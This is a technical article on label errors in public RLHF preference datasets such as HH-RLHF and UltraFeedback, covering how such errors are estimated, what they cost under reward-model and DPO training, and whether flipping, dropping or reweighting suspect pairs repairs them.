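# Measured gains from relabeling and cleaning existing preference datasets

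## Preference labels, their errors and the ways to repair them

Preference data record which of two responses from a language model someone judged better. Developers use them late in training, usually in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a similar method, to teach a model that already writes fluent text to give the kind of answers people want. Several large preference datasets are public, and many researchers working on alignment use the same few. Many of the judgments in these datasets look wrong or random, so researchers have corrected, removed or down-weighted the doubtful pairs, which is known as cleaning. Relabeling is the part of cleaning in which a person or a model judges existing pairs again and the new judgments replace the old. The prompts and responses already exist, so the main expense is the judging.

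### What a model learns from one pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A user who has been asking about dates says that board games are a great idea and asks for other recommendations. In the chosen response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to design a custom one for the couple. The rejected response suggests dancing, the beach, a long walk, cooking together or taking a class. Yeh and colleagues count this label as a plain mistake because only the rejected response answers the question.

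A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. To train one on pairs, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, write it as

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

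Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the label a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss matters more here. It equals one minus the probability, so the second pair has about seven times as much influence on the model's update as the first. A good model disagrees with a wrong label on a clear-cut pair, so these errors have the strongest influence. On the board-games pair, each training step lowers the score of the useful answer relative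 to the useless one.

The policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, then learns to earn high scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtract a penalty from the score, $\beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, so that the policy does not drift too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the penalized score gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $\beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the Bradley-Terry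 loss with log-ratios in place of scores:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant (often 0.1) that controls how close the policy stays to that copy. Training again averages the loss over the dataset. In both losses, a wrong label swaps the two terms, so training pushes in the opposite direction.

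### Five datasets that recur

Except for the summaries, the sizes below are for the dataset versions that *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) used to benchmark cleaning methods. They include test pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 169,352 | Anthropic's models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | The crowdworker holding the conversation |
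| OpenAI TL;DR | 64,832 | OpenAI's summarization models and the Reddit users who wrote the posts | Hired labelers, usually one per pair |
| UltraFeedback | 60,917 | 17 different models | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81,105 | Language models, answering machine-written harmful prompts in 19 categories | People and AI together |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | Various language models and some people | Crowdworkers |

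HH-RLHF is the noisiest of the well-known preference datasets by most accounts, partly because of how it was collected. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted freely with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which was then labeled as rejected. Anthropic let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected its regular workers for the quality of their dialogues, without filtering on agreement, and about 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. It left out comparisons where workers expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the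 rest equally.

OpenAI's summarization dataset covers a narrower task, with closer supervision of labelers. After paid training, the labelers compared short summaries of Reddit posts on a nine-point scale, and Stiennon and colleagues tracked how often each labeler agreed with the researchers.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of models, and had GPT-4, rather than people, rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Later users turned these ratings into preference pairs. Errors in the pairs therefore come from the 2023 version of GPT-4 or from the conversion, and a newer model can correct them without contradicting any human judgment.

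HelpSteer2 also began as ratings of each response on five aspects, and the version in the table adds direct comparisons, each with seven possible answers. PKU-SafeRLHF is available with either one overall preference per pair or separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How often people agree

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They compared about 320 pairs, so sampling error alone is around five points either way. They also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

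Closer supervision seems to help, but only up to a point. In the TL;DR data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers about 73%. On one subset with many researcher labels, labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time while the researchers matched each other only 73%, so careless labeling can hardly explain the remaining disagreement. When researchers discussed a comparison first, agreement rose to about 95%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI's later project on general instructions, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not.

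Agreement rates give a rough estimate of error rates if we assume that every pair has a right answer and that two judges miss it independently, each with probability $e$. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 73% then implies that each judge errs on about 16% of pairs, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. If Anthropic's researchers never erred, the crowdworkers' error rate on that sample would be 37%. These estimates all assume that every pair has a right answer, which is doubtful.

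Combining labels from several annotators raises these agreement figures. Stiennon and colleagues took the most common verdict of three labelers, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used up to five annotators per sample, kept only the three who agreed most, and removed annotators whom the project did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness. Because the process selects for agreement, some of that increase would appear even if the discarded ratings were just as good as the others.

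### Why estimates of the noise rate differ

The noise rate, written ε for training data and η for test data, is the share of labels that are wrong by some stated standard. Published estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 25% to 39%, and each uses a different standard.

Wang and colleagues count a label as suspect if ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF itself give the rejected response a higher score on average, which happens on about 25% of the training pairs. *RLTHF* (2025), a study of targeted human annotation, applies the same idea with one reward model and also reports 25% for HH-RLHF, along with 20% for TL;DR. The two HH-RLHF figures are hardly independent, and both rely on models that learned from the labels being checked. Such models reproduce errors that crowdworkers made consistently, so the method misses those errors, and it may also flag correct but unusual labels.

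Yeh and colleagues instead had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The majority judged the originally rejected response better in 25% of pairs. That matches the reward-model figure, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, and nobody has shown that the two methods identify the same pairs. The three annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.46).

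The highest figure comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels a trained classifier confidently contradicts. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. The training set has 160,800 pairs, half as many, so the samples appear to be single responses, each marked good or bad according to whether it won its comparison. If so, the 39% measures how often the classifier contradicts the label on a single response, which is harder to judge than a pair. A decent response that lost to an excellent one is marked bad, and a classifier that sees it alone may well contradict that mark even though the pair's label is right. The same analysis gives 48% for SHP, another set built from comparisons, but 6% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, where each response is graded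 separately. The 1.4% probably doesn't mean that PKU-SafeRLHF is almost free of error.

None of these estimates counts proven errors, because there is no set of known correct labels to check against. The nearest substitute is agreement among judges who did not learn from the same labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had AI judges confirm suspected errors in the HH-RLHF test set. Models trained for alignment disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of these, and on 87% to 95% where judges from three model families were unanimous. This agreement makes a real mistake more likely, although models with similar training can also share a bias. The 25% is best read as a plausible estimate of how much of the data is disputed, and it is not comparable to the 39%, which measures something else.

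### Kinds of fault, and what repairs them

Labels can be disputed for reasons other than annotator error. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the notes of their three relabelers: mislabeling, subjective questions that lack context, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, harmful suggestions in both responses, and misinformation or irrelevance in both responses.

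The board-games pair is an example of mislabeling, the only fault that flipping (swapping chosen and rejected) repairs. The flipped pair stays in the dataset and now trains the model to prefer the better response.

Subjective questions tend to produce pairs with no real winner. When a user asks for more things to do in San Diego, one response suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other suggests shopping and craft beer, and the better answer depends on who is asking. Wang and colleagues give an even closer example, in which a user wants help with a running routine and both responses only ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. Flipping such a label replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Dropping the pair from the dataset, or giving it less weight in the loss, at least stops the model from learning a nonexistent difference.

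Problems with criteria and thresholds arise when annotators see the same qualities but weigh them differently. In one example, a user wants software to read e-books aloud. The chosen response asks about budget and format, while the rejected one immediately names some products. An annotator who values precision and one who values speed will disagree, though neither has made a mistake. Flipping the label settles such a case only after someone has decided which criterion counts, so it is better to judge the pair again under a clearer instruction. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides some evidence for this. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

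In other pairs, both responses are bad. For example, a user asks whether to rob the neighbor's house late at night, and both responses go along with the plan. Training on such a pair favors one harmful answer over another, whichever is labeled "chosen". HH-RLHF's annotators had no way to reject both responses. The relabelers did, and they rejected both in another 25% of the 160 pairs, about as many as they found reversed. Dropping such pairs can help, but flipping their labels cannot.

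Sometimes the prompt is at fault. Yeh and colleagues cite bare greetings and a request to guess the user's eye color, and they note that a poor reply early in a conversation becomes part of the prompt for every later pair. Flipping the label doesn't make such a pair informative, so again the only option is to drop it.

Among pairs that the relabelers disagreed on or marked "both are bad", Yeh and colleagues attribute 37% to thresholds, 29% to criteria, 28% to subjectivity and 2% to mislabeling. The 2% should not be read as the overall rate of mislabeling, because the breakdown leaves out pairs where the relabelers agreed that the rejected response was better, and mislabeling would mostly appear there.

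Dropping suspect pairs deals with more kinds of problems than flipping their labels, though it may not always be the safer choice. Yeh and Li inspected 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that a majority vote of six reward models had marked as unreliable. Many had prompts that were greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions with no data supplied. Some of the marked pairs had correct labels, which flipping would have made wrong. Flipping a batch of suspect pairs reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the labels in the batch were wrong.

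But dropping pairs discards good ones along with bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that filtering the TL;DR data generally hurt reward-model accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing workers with poor agreement did not help either. Their data had gone through much more quality control than HH-RLHF, so there may have been less to gain from filtering.

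### What the studies measure

Since no answer key exists, studies judge a cleaned dataset by the models that come out of it.

Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs kept out of training on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Cui and colleagues' reward model, for instance, reached 71.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The labels of held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same sort of errors. A reward-model benchmark score is the same kind of accuracy on a fixed public test. The best known is RewardBench, whose makers manually removed pairs with incorrect labels.

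Policies are usually evaluated by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the retrained policy's response to a baseline's. The judge may be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. Yeh and Li report a win-tie rate, which counts ties as successes, so two equally good policies can score above one half. Average gold reward is the mean score a policy's responses receive from a gold reward model, which is a reward model treated as the standard. Its units are arbitrary, so only figures from the same gold model are comparable.

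Best-of-N selection tests a reward model without training a policy. An unchanged language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a judge compares the picks with a baseline.

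## What a corrected label should be worth: theory and deliberate label flipping

Researchers can estimate how much a model should gain from cleaner labels before cleaning a real dataset. A short calculation covers random errors, and several groups have tested the idea by deliberately swapping chosen and rejected responses.

### The clean-equivalent formula

At the start of training, a reward model gives both responses in a pair about the same score, so every pair pushes the model about equally hard, in a direction set by its label. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, that share of the pairs pushes in the wrong direction. The average push is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε times what it would be if every label were correct.

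Pairs also differ in topic, length and wording, which scatters the individual pushes around their average. Wrong labels leave this scatter about as large as before, and averaging over $n$ pairs reduces it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The signal relative to the scatter is therefore proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}$. A clean dataset of $m$ pairs would reach $\sqrt{m}$, so the number of clean pairs that carry the same information is

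$$n_{\text{clean}} = n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

If a quarter of the labels in a set of 100,000 pairs are wrong, the set is worth 100,000 × 0.5², or 25,000 clean pairs. Correcting 15,000 of the wrong labels lowers the noise rate to 10% and raises the set's worth to 64,000 clean pairs, the same as having 2.56 times as many pairs at the old noise rate. Each correction therefore adds the equivalent of 2.6 clean pairs, while another unchecked pair at 25% noise adds only 0.25. By this count, one corrected label is worth about ten more unchecked pairs. This comparison overstates the benefit of relabeling, since someone has to judge many correct pairs to find the wrong ones, and the price of those judgments matters as much as the ratio.

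The formula assumes that every pair has a right answer, that all pairs are equally informative, and that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the pair contains. It also measures information, and accuracy rises slowly with information. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues of 1.1 points of reward-model accuracy per doubling of the TL;DR data. It also reports 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling on PKU-SafeRLHF, where extra data helped most. Cutting the noise rate from 25% to 10% gives a factor of 2.56, or 1.36 doublings, so it should add about 1.5 points on TL;DR and 3 to 6 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These estimates are a useful comparison when a cleaning method reports a much larger gain.

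### When flipping beats dropping

The same formula can compare the two main repairs, flipping the flagged labels and dropping the flagged pairs. Suppose 25,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong and a detector flags 25,000 pairs, but only 60% of its flags are right. It catches 15,000 wrong labels, misses 10,000, and flags 10,000 correct ones. Flipping every flagged label fixes the 15,000 but introduces 10,000 new errors, leaving 20,000 wrong labels among 100,000, or 36,000 clean equivalents. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves 75,000 with 10,000 errors, or 40,300 clean equivalents. If 80% of the flags are right, flipping does better, with 64,000 clean equivalents to 56,300 for dropping.

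| Share of flags that are right | Flip flagged pairs | Drop flagged pairs | Weight each group by its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16,000 | 27,000 | 28,000 |
| 60% | 36,000 | 40,300 | 41,300 |
| 68% | 46,200 | 46,400 | 49,700 |
| 80% | 64,000 | 56,300 | 65,300 |
| 90% | 81,000 | 65,300 | 81,300 |

The untouched dataset is worth 25,000. Flipping the flagged labels improves on that when more than half of the flags are right, but it beats dropping the flagged pairs only when more than about 68% are right. Dropping starts to help at 37%, so even a mediocre detector is accurate enough for it.

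In a cleaner dataset, a detector has to be more accurate before flipping the labels it flags is worthwhile. For a small flagged batch, the break-even point is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)/4, where ε is the share of all labels that are wrong. This is 62.5% when a quarter of labels are wrong and 70% when a tenth are.

The last column shows what one could achieve by knowing how reliable each group of labels is. After flipping any group that is mostly wrong, the best weight for each group is proportional to one minus twice its noise rate. This weighting beats flipping and dropping in every row, though often only slightly. Methods that adjust each pair's influence without deciding outright whether its label is wrong rely on the same reasoning.

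### A loss that allows for random errors

A trainer who knows only the overall noise rate can leave the labels alone and change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take the DPO loss on a pair as labeled, $L$, and subtract a share of the loss on the same pair with its label reversed, $L_{\text{rev}}$:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

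Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Let $L^*$ be the loss on the correct label and $L^*_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the wrong one. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L^* - \varepsilon L^*_{\text{rev}}$ when the label is right, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $(1-\varepsilon)L^*_{\text{rev}} - \varepsilon L^*$ when it is wrong, which has probability $\varepsilon$. In the average, the $L^*_{\text{rev}}$ terms cancel and $L^*$ has the coefficient $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by the denominator, which is also $1-2\varepsilon$, leaves $L^*$.

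The robust loss removes the bias from label noise but not the variance. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence on the update never exceeds 1. The robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the influence of every pair, which is 0.5 at 25% noise and 2 at 40%. This moves the model faster in the right direction on average, but each mislabeled pair also pushes it harder in the wrong direction.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to

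$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy. To keep this bound fixed as noise rises, $n$ has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is the clean-equivalent formula turned around: four times the data at 25% noise and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and a starting policy that covers those features well. It also gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so it doesn't prove that a real model needs all of that extra data.

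In their main test, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true rewards. They flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, while the robust loss and DPO on clean labels both earned 0.99. The task was easy for the method because the team flipped labels at random and had first removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

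Of the four values of ε tried on HH-RLHF, where the true noise rate is unknown, 0.1 gave the best accuracy. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, the robust loss improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The best ε is well below the 25% noise rate that relabeling studies suggest for this dataset. Either most of the disputed labels don't behave like random flips, or ε works here as a training setting whose best value is a poor measure of the noise in the data.

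### Flipping labels under a reward model

Shen and colleagues flipped increasing shares of the labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each version. They conclude that accuracy, including on RewardBench, hardly changes until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept about 92% to 95% of their peak accuracy on UltraFeedback and the arena votes, 85% to 94% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 79% to 93% on HH-RLHF.

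These percentages overstate how robust the models are, because random guessing already scores 50%. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that keeps 93% of it scores 65%, and has lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it scores 55% and has lost about three quarters.

Still, the losses are small for so many flipped labels, and the clean-equivalent formula helps explain why. Flipping 30% of the labels at random multiplies a dataset's clean equivalent by 0.4², or 0.16, whatever its noise rate was before, so it should do about as much harm as discarding 84% of the pairs. When Shen and colleagues trained on subsets, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach more than 95% of the full dataset's accuracy, while PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. The formula correctly predicts a mild loss, but HH-RLHF lost more than it implies, possibly because a model trained on the whole flipped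 dataset also has many wrong labels to memorize.

Accuracy held up, but as the noise increased, the probability that the models gave to the chosen response moved toward 0.5, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If people would prefer a response 95% of the time and 30% of the labels are then flipped, the data show a preference of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. A model that fits these data perfectly still ranks the pair correctly, but its score gap shrinks from 2.9 to 0.75. Calibration error, the average difference between confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on UltraFeedback. This is weak evidence that noise helps, because a model that always outputs 0.5 has no calibration error on such data.

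How much label noise a model can tolerate depends on how distinctly it represents preferred and rejected cases. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that early in training, the error rate stays near zero up to some noise rate just below one half, provided the two kinds of cases form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation. With looser clusters, the model needs more data to tolerate the same noise, and the amount needed again grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

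They then flipped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's datasets of statements about model behavior. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters separated the statements about willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot communicate) more than three times as widely as those about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the acausal-trade set held to a higher noise rate and then dropped steeply, while accuracy on the other set declined more steadily. An instruction-tuned version of the model tolerated noise best and a smaller model worst, which matches how widely each separated the statements. The two sets are simpler than open-ended chat, but they suggest why HH-RLHF suffered most in the earlier experiment. Its paired responses are much more alike than UltraFeedback's by a standard measure of text similarity. HH-RLHF may also have had more wrong labels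 to begin with.

Two reward studies from 2026 fit the same pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is gentler than flipping them because about half of the random labels are correct by chance. The average RewardBench score fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 0.757 with half replaced, and to 0.532 with all replaced. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions, and the improvement with scale followed the same curve as on clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. Under the paper's theory, the curve should also hold with noisy labels, but only at higher numbers of comparisons.

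### Flipping labels under a policy

Policies appear more sensitive to label noise. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) labeled pairs of responses with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter policy on them by DPO. The gold model then compared the policy's responses with the starting model's. They ran the experiment on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, five to ten times per setting.

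Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still beat the starting model at 45% noise and fell behind it only when the labels were random. The 30-point drop reported in the abstract for 10 more points of noise therefore applies to the upper end of the noise range, above most estimates for public datasets.

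The formula predicts the bend in the curve if quality rises by a similar amount with each doubling of clean data. Increasing noise from 0% to 10% loses the equivalent of about two thirds of a doubling. Increasing it from 30% to 40% loses the equivalent of two doublings, and going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining value of the data.

So the two experiments agree more than their summaries suggest, because both show modest harm at first and a collapse near 50%. Part of the remaining difference comes from what each one measures. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas a policy also depends on the size of the gap. With β set to 1, a score gap of 2.9 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better response by 19, and a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by about 2. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce a policy that has barely moved from its starting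 point. If this is what happens, a stronger penalty for leaving the starting point should not help. Gao and colleagues found that it did not, and that it sometimes made results worse.

The test labels differ too. Gao and colleagues graded policies with the same gold model that supplied the clean labels, so their starting noise rate was zero by definition. Shen and colleagues tested on held-out labels with natural errors, which blur any change in accuracy. Gao and colleagues also drew both responses in a pair from a single model, which probably made them hard to tell apart. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations by training reward models and policies on the same flipped pairs and grading both against clean labels.

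Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, repeated the experiment with newer methods and found policies just as easy to damage. They flipped 5% to 30% of the UltraFeedback labels at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared it with the same model trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50% means parity. Four of the six methods, all designed to improve on DPO or to resist noise, started between 47% and 52% and fell to between 27% and 39%. The other two, including their own, stayed above 50% throughout. Each result comes from one training run and a small set of test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but drops of 20 points are too large to attribute to chance alone.

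### Errors that depend on the pair

Real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close, long or confusing, and they may share a liking for some irrelevant feature. Because these errors are not random, the formula fails in one of two ways, depending on what the errors have in common.

Gao and colleagues found that label noise concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as random flips at the same noise rate, even though little separates the responses in those pairs. They tested two versions. In one, the chance of a wrong label rose as the gold scores got closer. In the other, they added random error to the scores before comparing them, which also mostly reverses close pairs.

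The three kinds of noise differed in how well filtering worked against them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs where the gold model saw a clear difference, regardless of the noisy label. This did nothing against random flips, because the clear pairs were as noisy as the rest. It consistently improved the policy under the other two kinds of noise, even at a threshold that discarded more than half of the data. A much stricter threshold did harm because it left too few pairs. These are best-case results for filtering, since a real project has no gold model to identify the close pairs.

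Errors that follow a visible feature do a different kind of damage, because the model can learn them as a rule. This can happen if annotators systematically mislabel pairs with long responses, for example. More data with the same errors only reinforces the rule, so the clean-equivalent formula understates the value of correcting the labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated such errors in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They built a small model that assigns each pair a flipping probability based on features such as response length, then flipped the pairs that scored above 0.8.

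On HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses, ordinary DPO was 98.9% accurate without flips. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped, it scored 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% on clean test pairs. A model that had learned the flips perfectly would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. If the flips had been random, the wide gap should have protected the model, so it seems to have learned most of the errors as if they were real preferences.

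Flipping 10% of the labels cut the policy's win rate against the starting model from 87% to 34%, a much larger drop than in its accuracy at ranking pairs. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, accuracy fell from 68% to 52% while the win rate varied between 56% and 67% with no steady trend. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how label errors affect a policy, since it can understate or overstate the harm.

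Xu and colleagues' remedy gives every pair its own error rate, $\varepsilon_x$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy being trained gives to the label as recorded, their loss is

$$L_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

A second, much smaller model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from response length, text predictability, and the score gap, and training alternates between the two models. A pair has its normal influence when $\varepsilon_x$ = 0 and none when $\varepsilon_x$ = 0.5, as if it had been dropped. Above 0.5 the update reverses, as if the label had been flipped. Robust DPO cannot make these distinctions because it treats all pairs as equally likely to be mislabeled. When 40% of the UltraFeedback labels were flipped based on features of the pairs, robust DPO's accuracy was 47.7%, below both ordinary DPO and guessing. Accuracy with the new loss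 was 70.8%, and 78.9% with a larger Llama model.

That success is partly due to the design of the test. The simulated errors came from the same kind of model that the method uses to find them, although Xu and colleagues made detection harder by limiting the detector to length features. When no flips were added and only natural errors remained, the method beat ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback by about 5 points of accuracy, but the two had practically the same win rate. This comparison is more relevant to anyone cleaning a public dataset, and it shows a much smaller gain than the simulations do.

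Cho and colleagues' method also judges each pair during training, by how strongly the policy contradicts the label, and treats the pair as some mixture of correct, flipped and tied. They argue that correcting a label preserves information that dropping it would waste. As evidence, they report that removing the reversing step lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. Reducing the influence of doubtful pairs without reversing them gave 53.4%. These averages cover four test sets chosen because the trend was clearest there. On two of the omitted sets, the full method scored below ordinary DPO.

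The method's detector would be too weak to justify simply reversing the labels it flags. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the detector rated a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random untouched one 73% of the time. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, only about 42% of the most suspicious fifth of pairs would be flipped ones. By the clean-equivalent formula, reversing that whole fifth would lower the value of 100,000 pairs from 36,000 clean pairs to about 29,000, while dropping it would raise the value to about 40,000. Correction can still help with such a detector if the method reverses only the most certain cases or, as this one does, gives doubtful cases a small weight.

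## Cleaning a dataset without an outside judge

Cho and colleagues' detector relies only on the policy being trained. Several other methods also use a model trained on the same dataset to look for wrong labels, which avoids paying for new human judgments or a stronger model.

### Why a model contradicts some of its own training labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one response answers the question and the other dodges it, and annotators mistakenly chose the dodge in 250 of them. A reward model that cannot tell these 250 pairs from the other 750 minimizes its loss by giving the answer a 75% chance of being preferred in every pair, which means scoring it 1.1 points above the dodge. In the 250 mislabeled pairs, the chosen response therefore scores 1.1 points below the rejected one. This negative gap is a sign that the label may be wrong, even though the model trained on it.

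Early in training, the gaps carry little information because the model has not yet learned the pattern. After many passes over the data, a large network can memorize individual pairs, and the gaps on mislabeled ones turn positive. Training on one part of the data and checking the rest avoids this memorization problem.

When errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, flipping can make the labels worse. Suppose annotators wrongly chose a long, padded response over a short, better one in 60% of the pairs that offered this choice. The model then learns to prefer padding and flags the correct 40% of labels as errors. Flipping them raises the error rate for these pairs from 60% to 100%. A low overall noise rate doesn't prevent this, because most labels need to be right within each kind of pair that the model can recognize.

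A minority preference also looks just like a labeling error. If 30% of annotators prefer brief answers, the model scores their choices lower, and flipping those labels removes a real preference from the data.

### Ten reward models on HH-RLHF

Wang and colleagues developed this idea into a cleaning method in January 2024 and published a peer-reviewed version later that year as *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. Their estimate that 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are suspect came from ten reward models, all started from Llama-2-7B and trained on the pairs in different orders. For every pair, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten score gaps.

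In one training pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one," while the rejected response explains several strategies. The mean gap is −5.86 and the standard deviation only 0.75, so all ten models scored the rejected response higher. At the other extreme, a refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16 points above a response that gave one. The ten models agreed closely on most pairs, so a single model might find many of the same errors with about a tenth of the compute.

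To test whether the gaps point to real errors, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted them by mean gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of the group nearest zero and 95.6% of the highest. If GPT-4 is right, about 84% of the labels in the lowest group are wrong, well above the roughly 62.5% at which flipping a small batch beats dropping it. Flipping would gain nothing in the group nearest zero, whose 500 pairs are worth about four clean ones by the clean-equivalent formula. The team used GPT-4 only to check the method, not to clean the data, but it may share some biases with the reward models, such as a preference for detail, which would inflate these figures.

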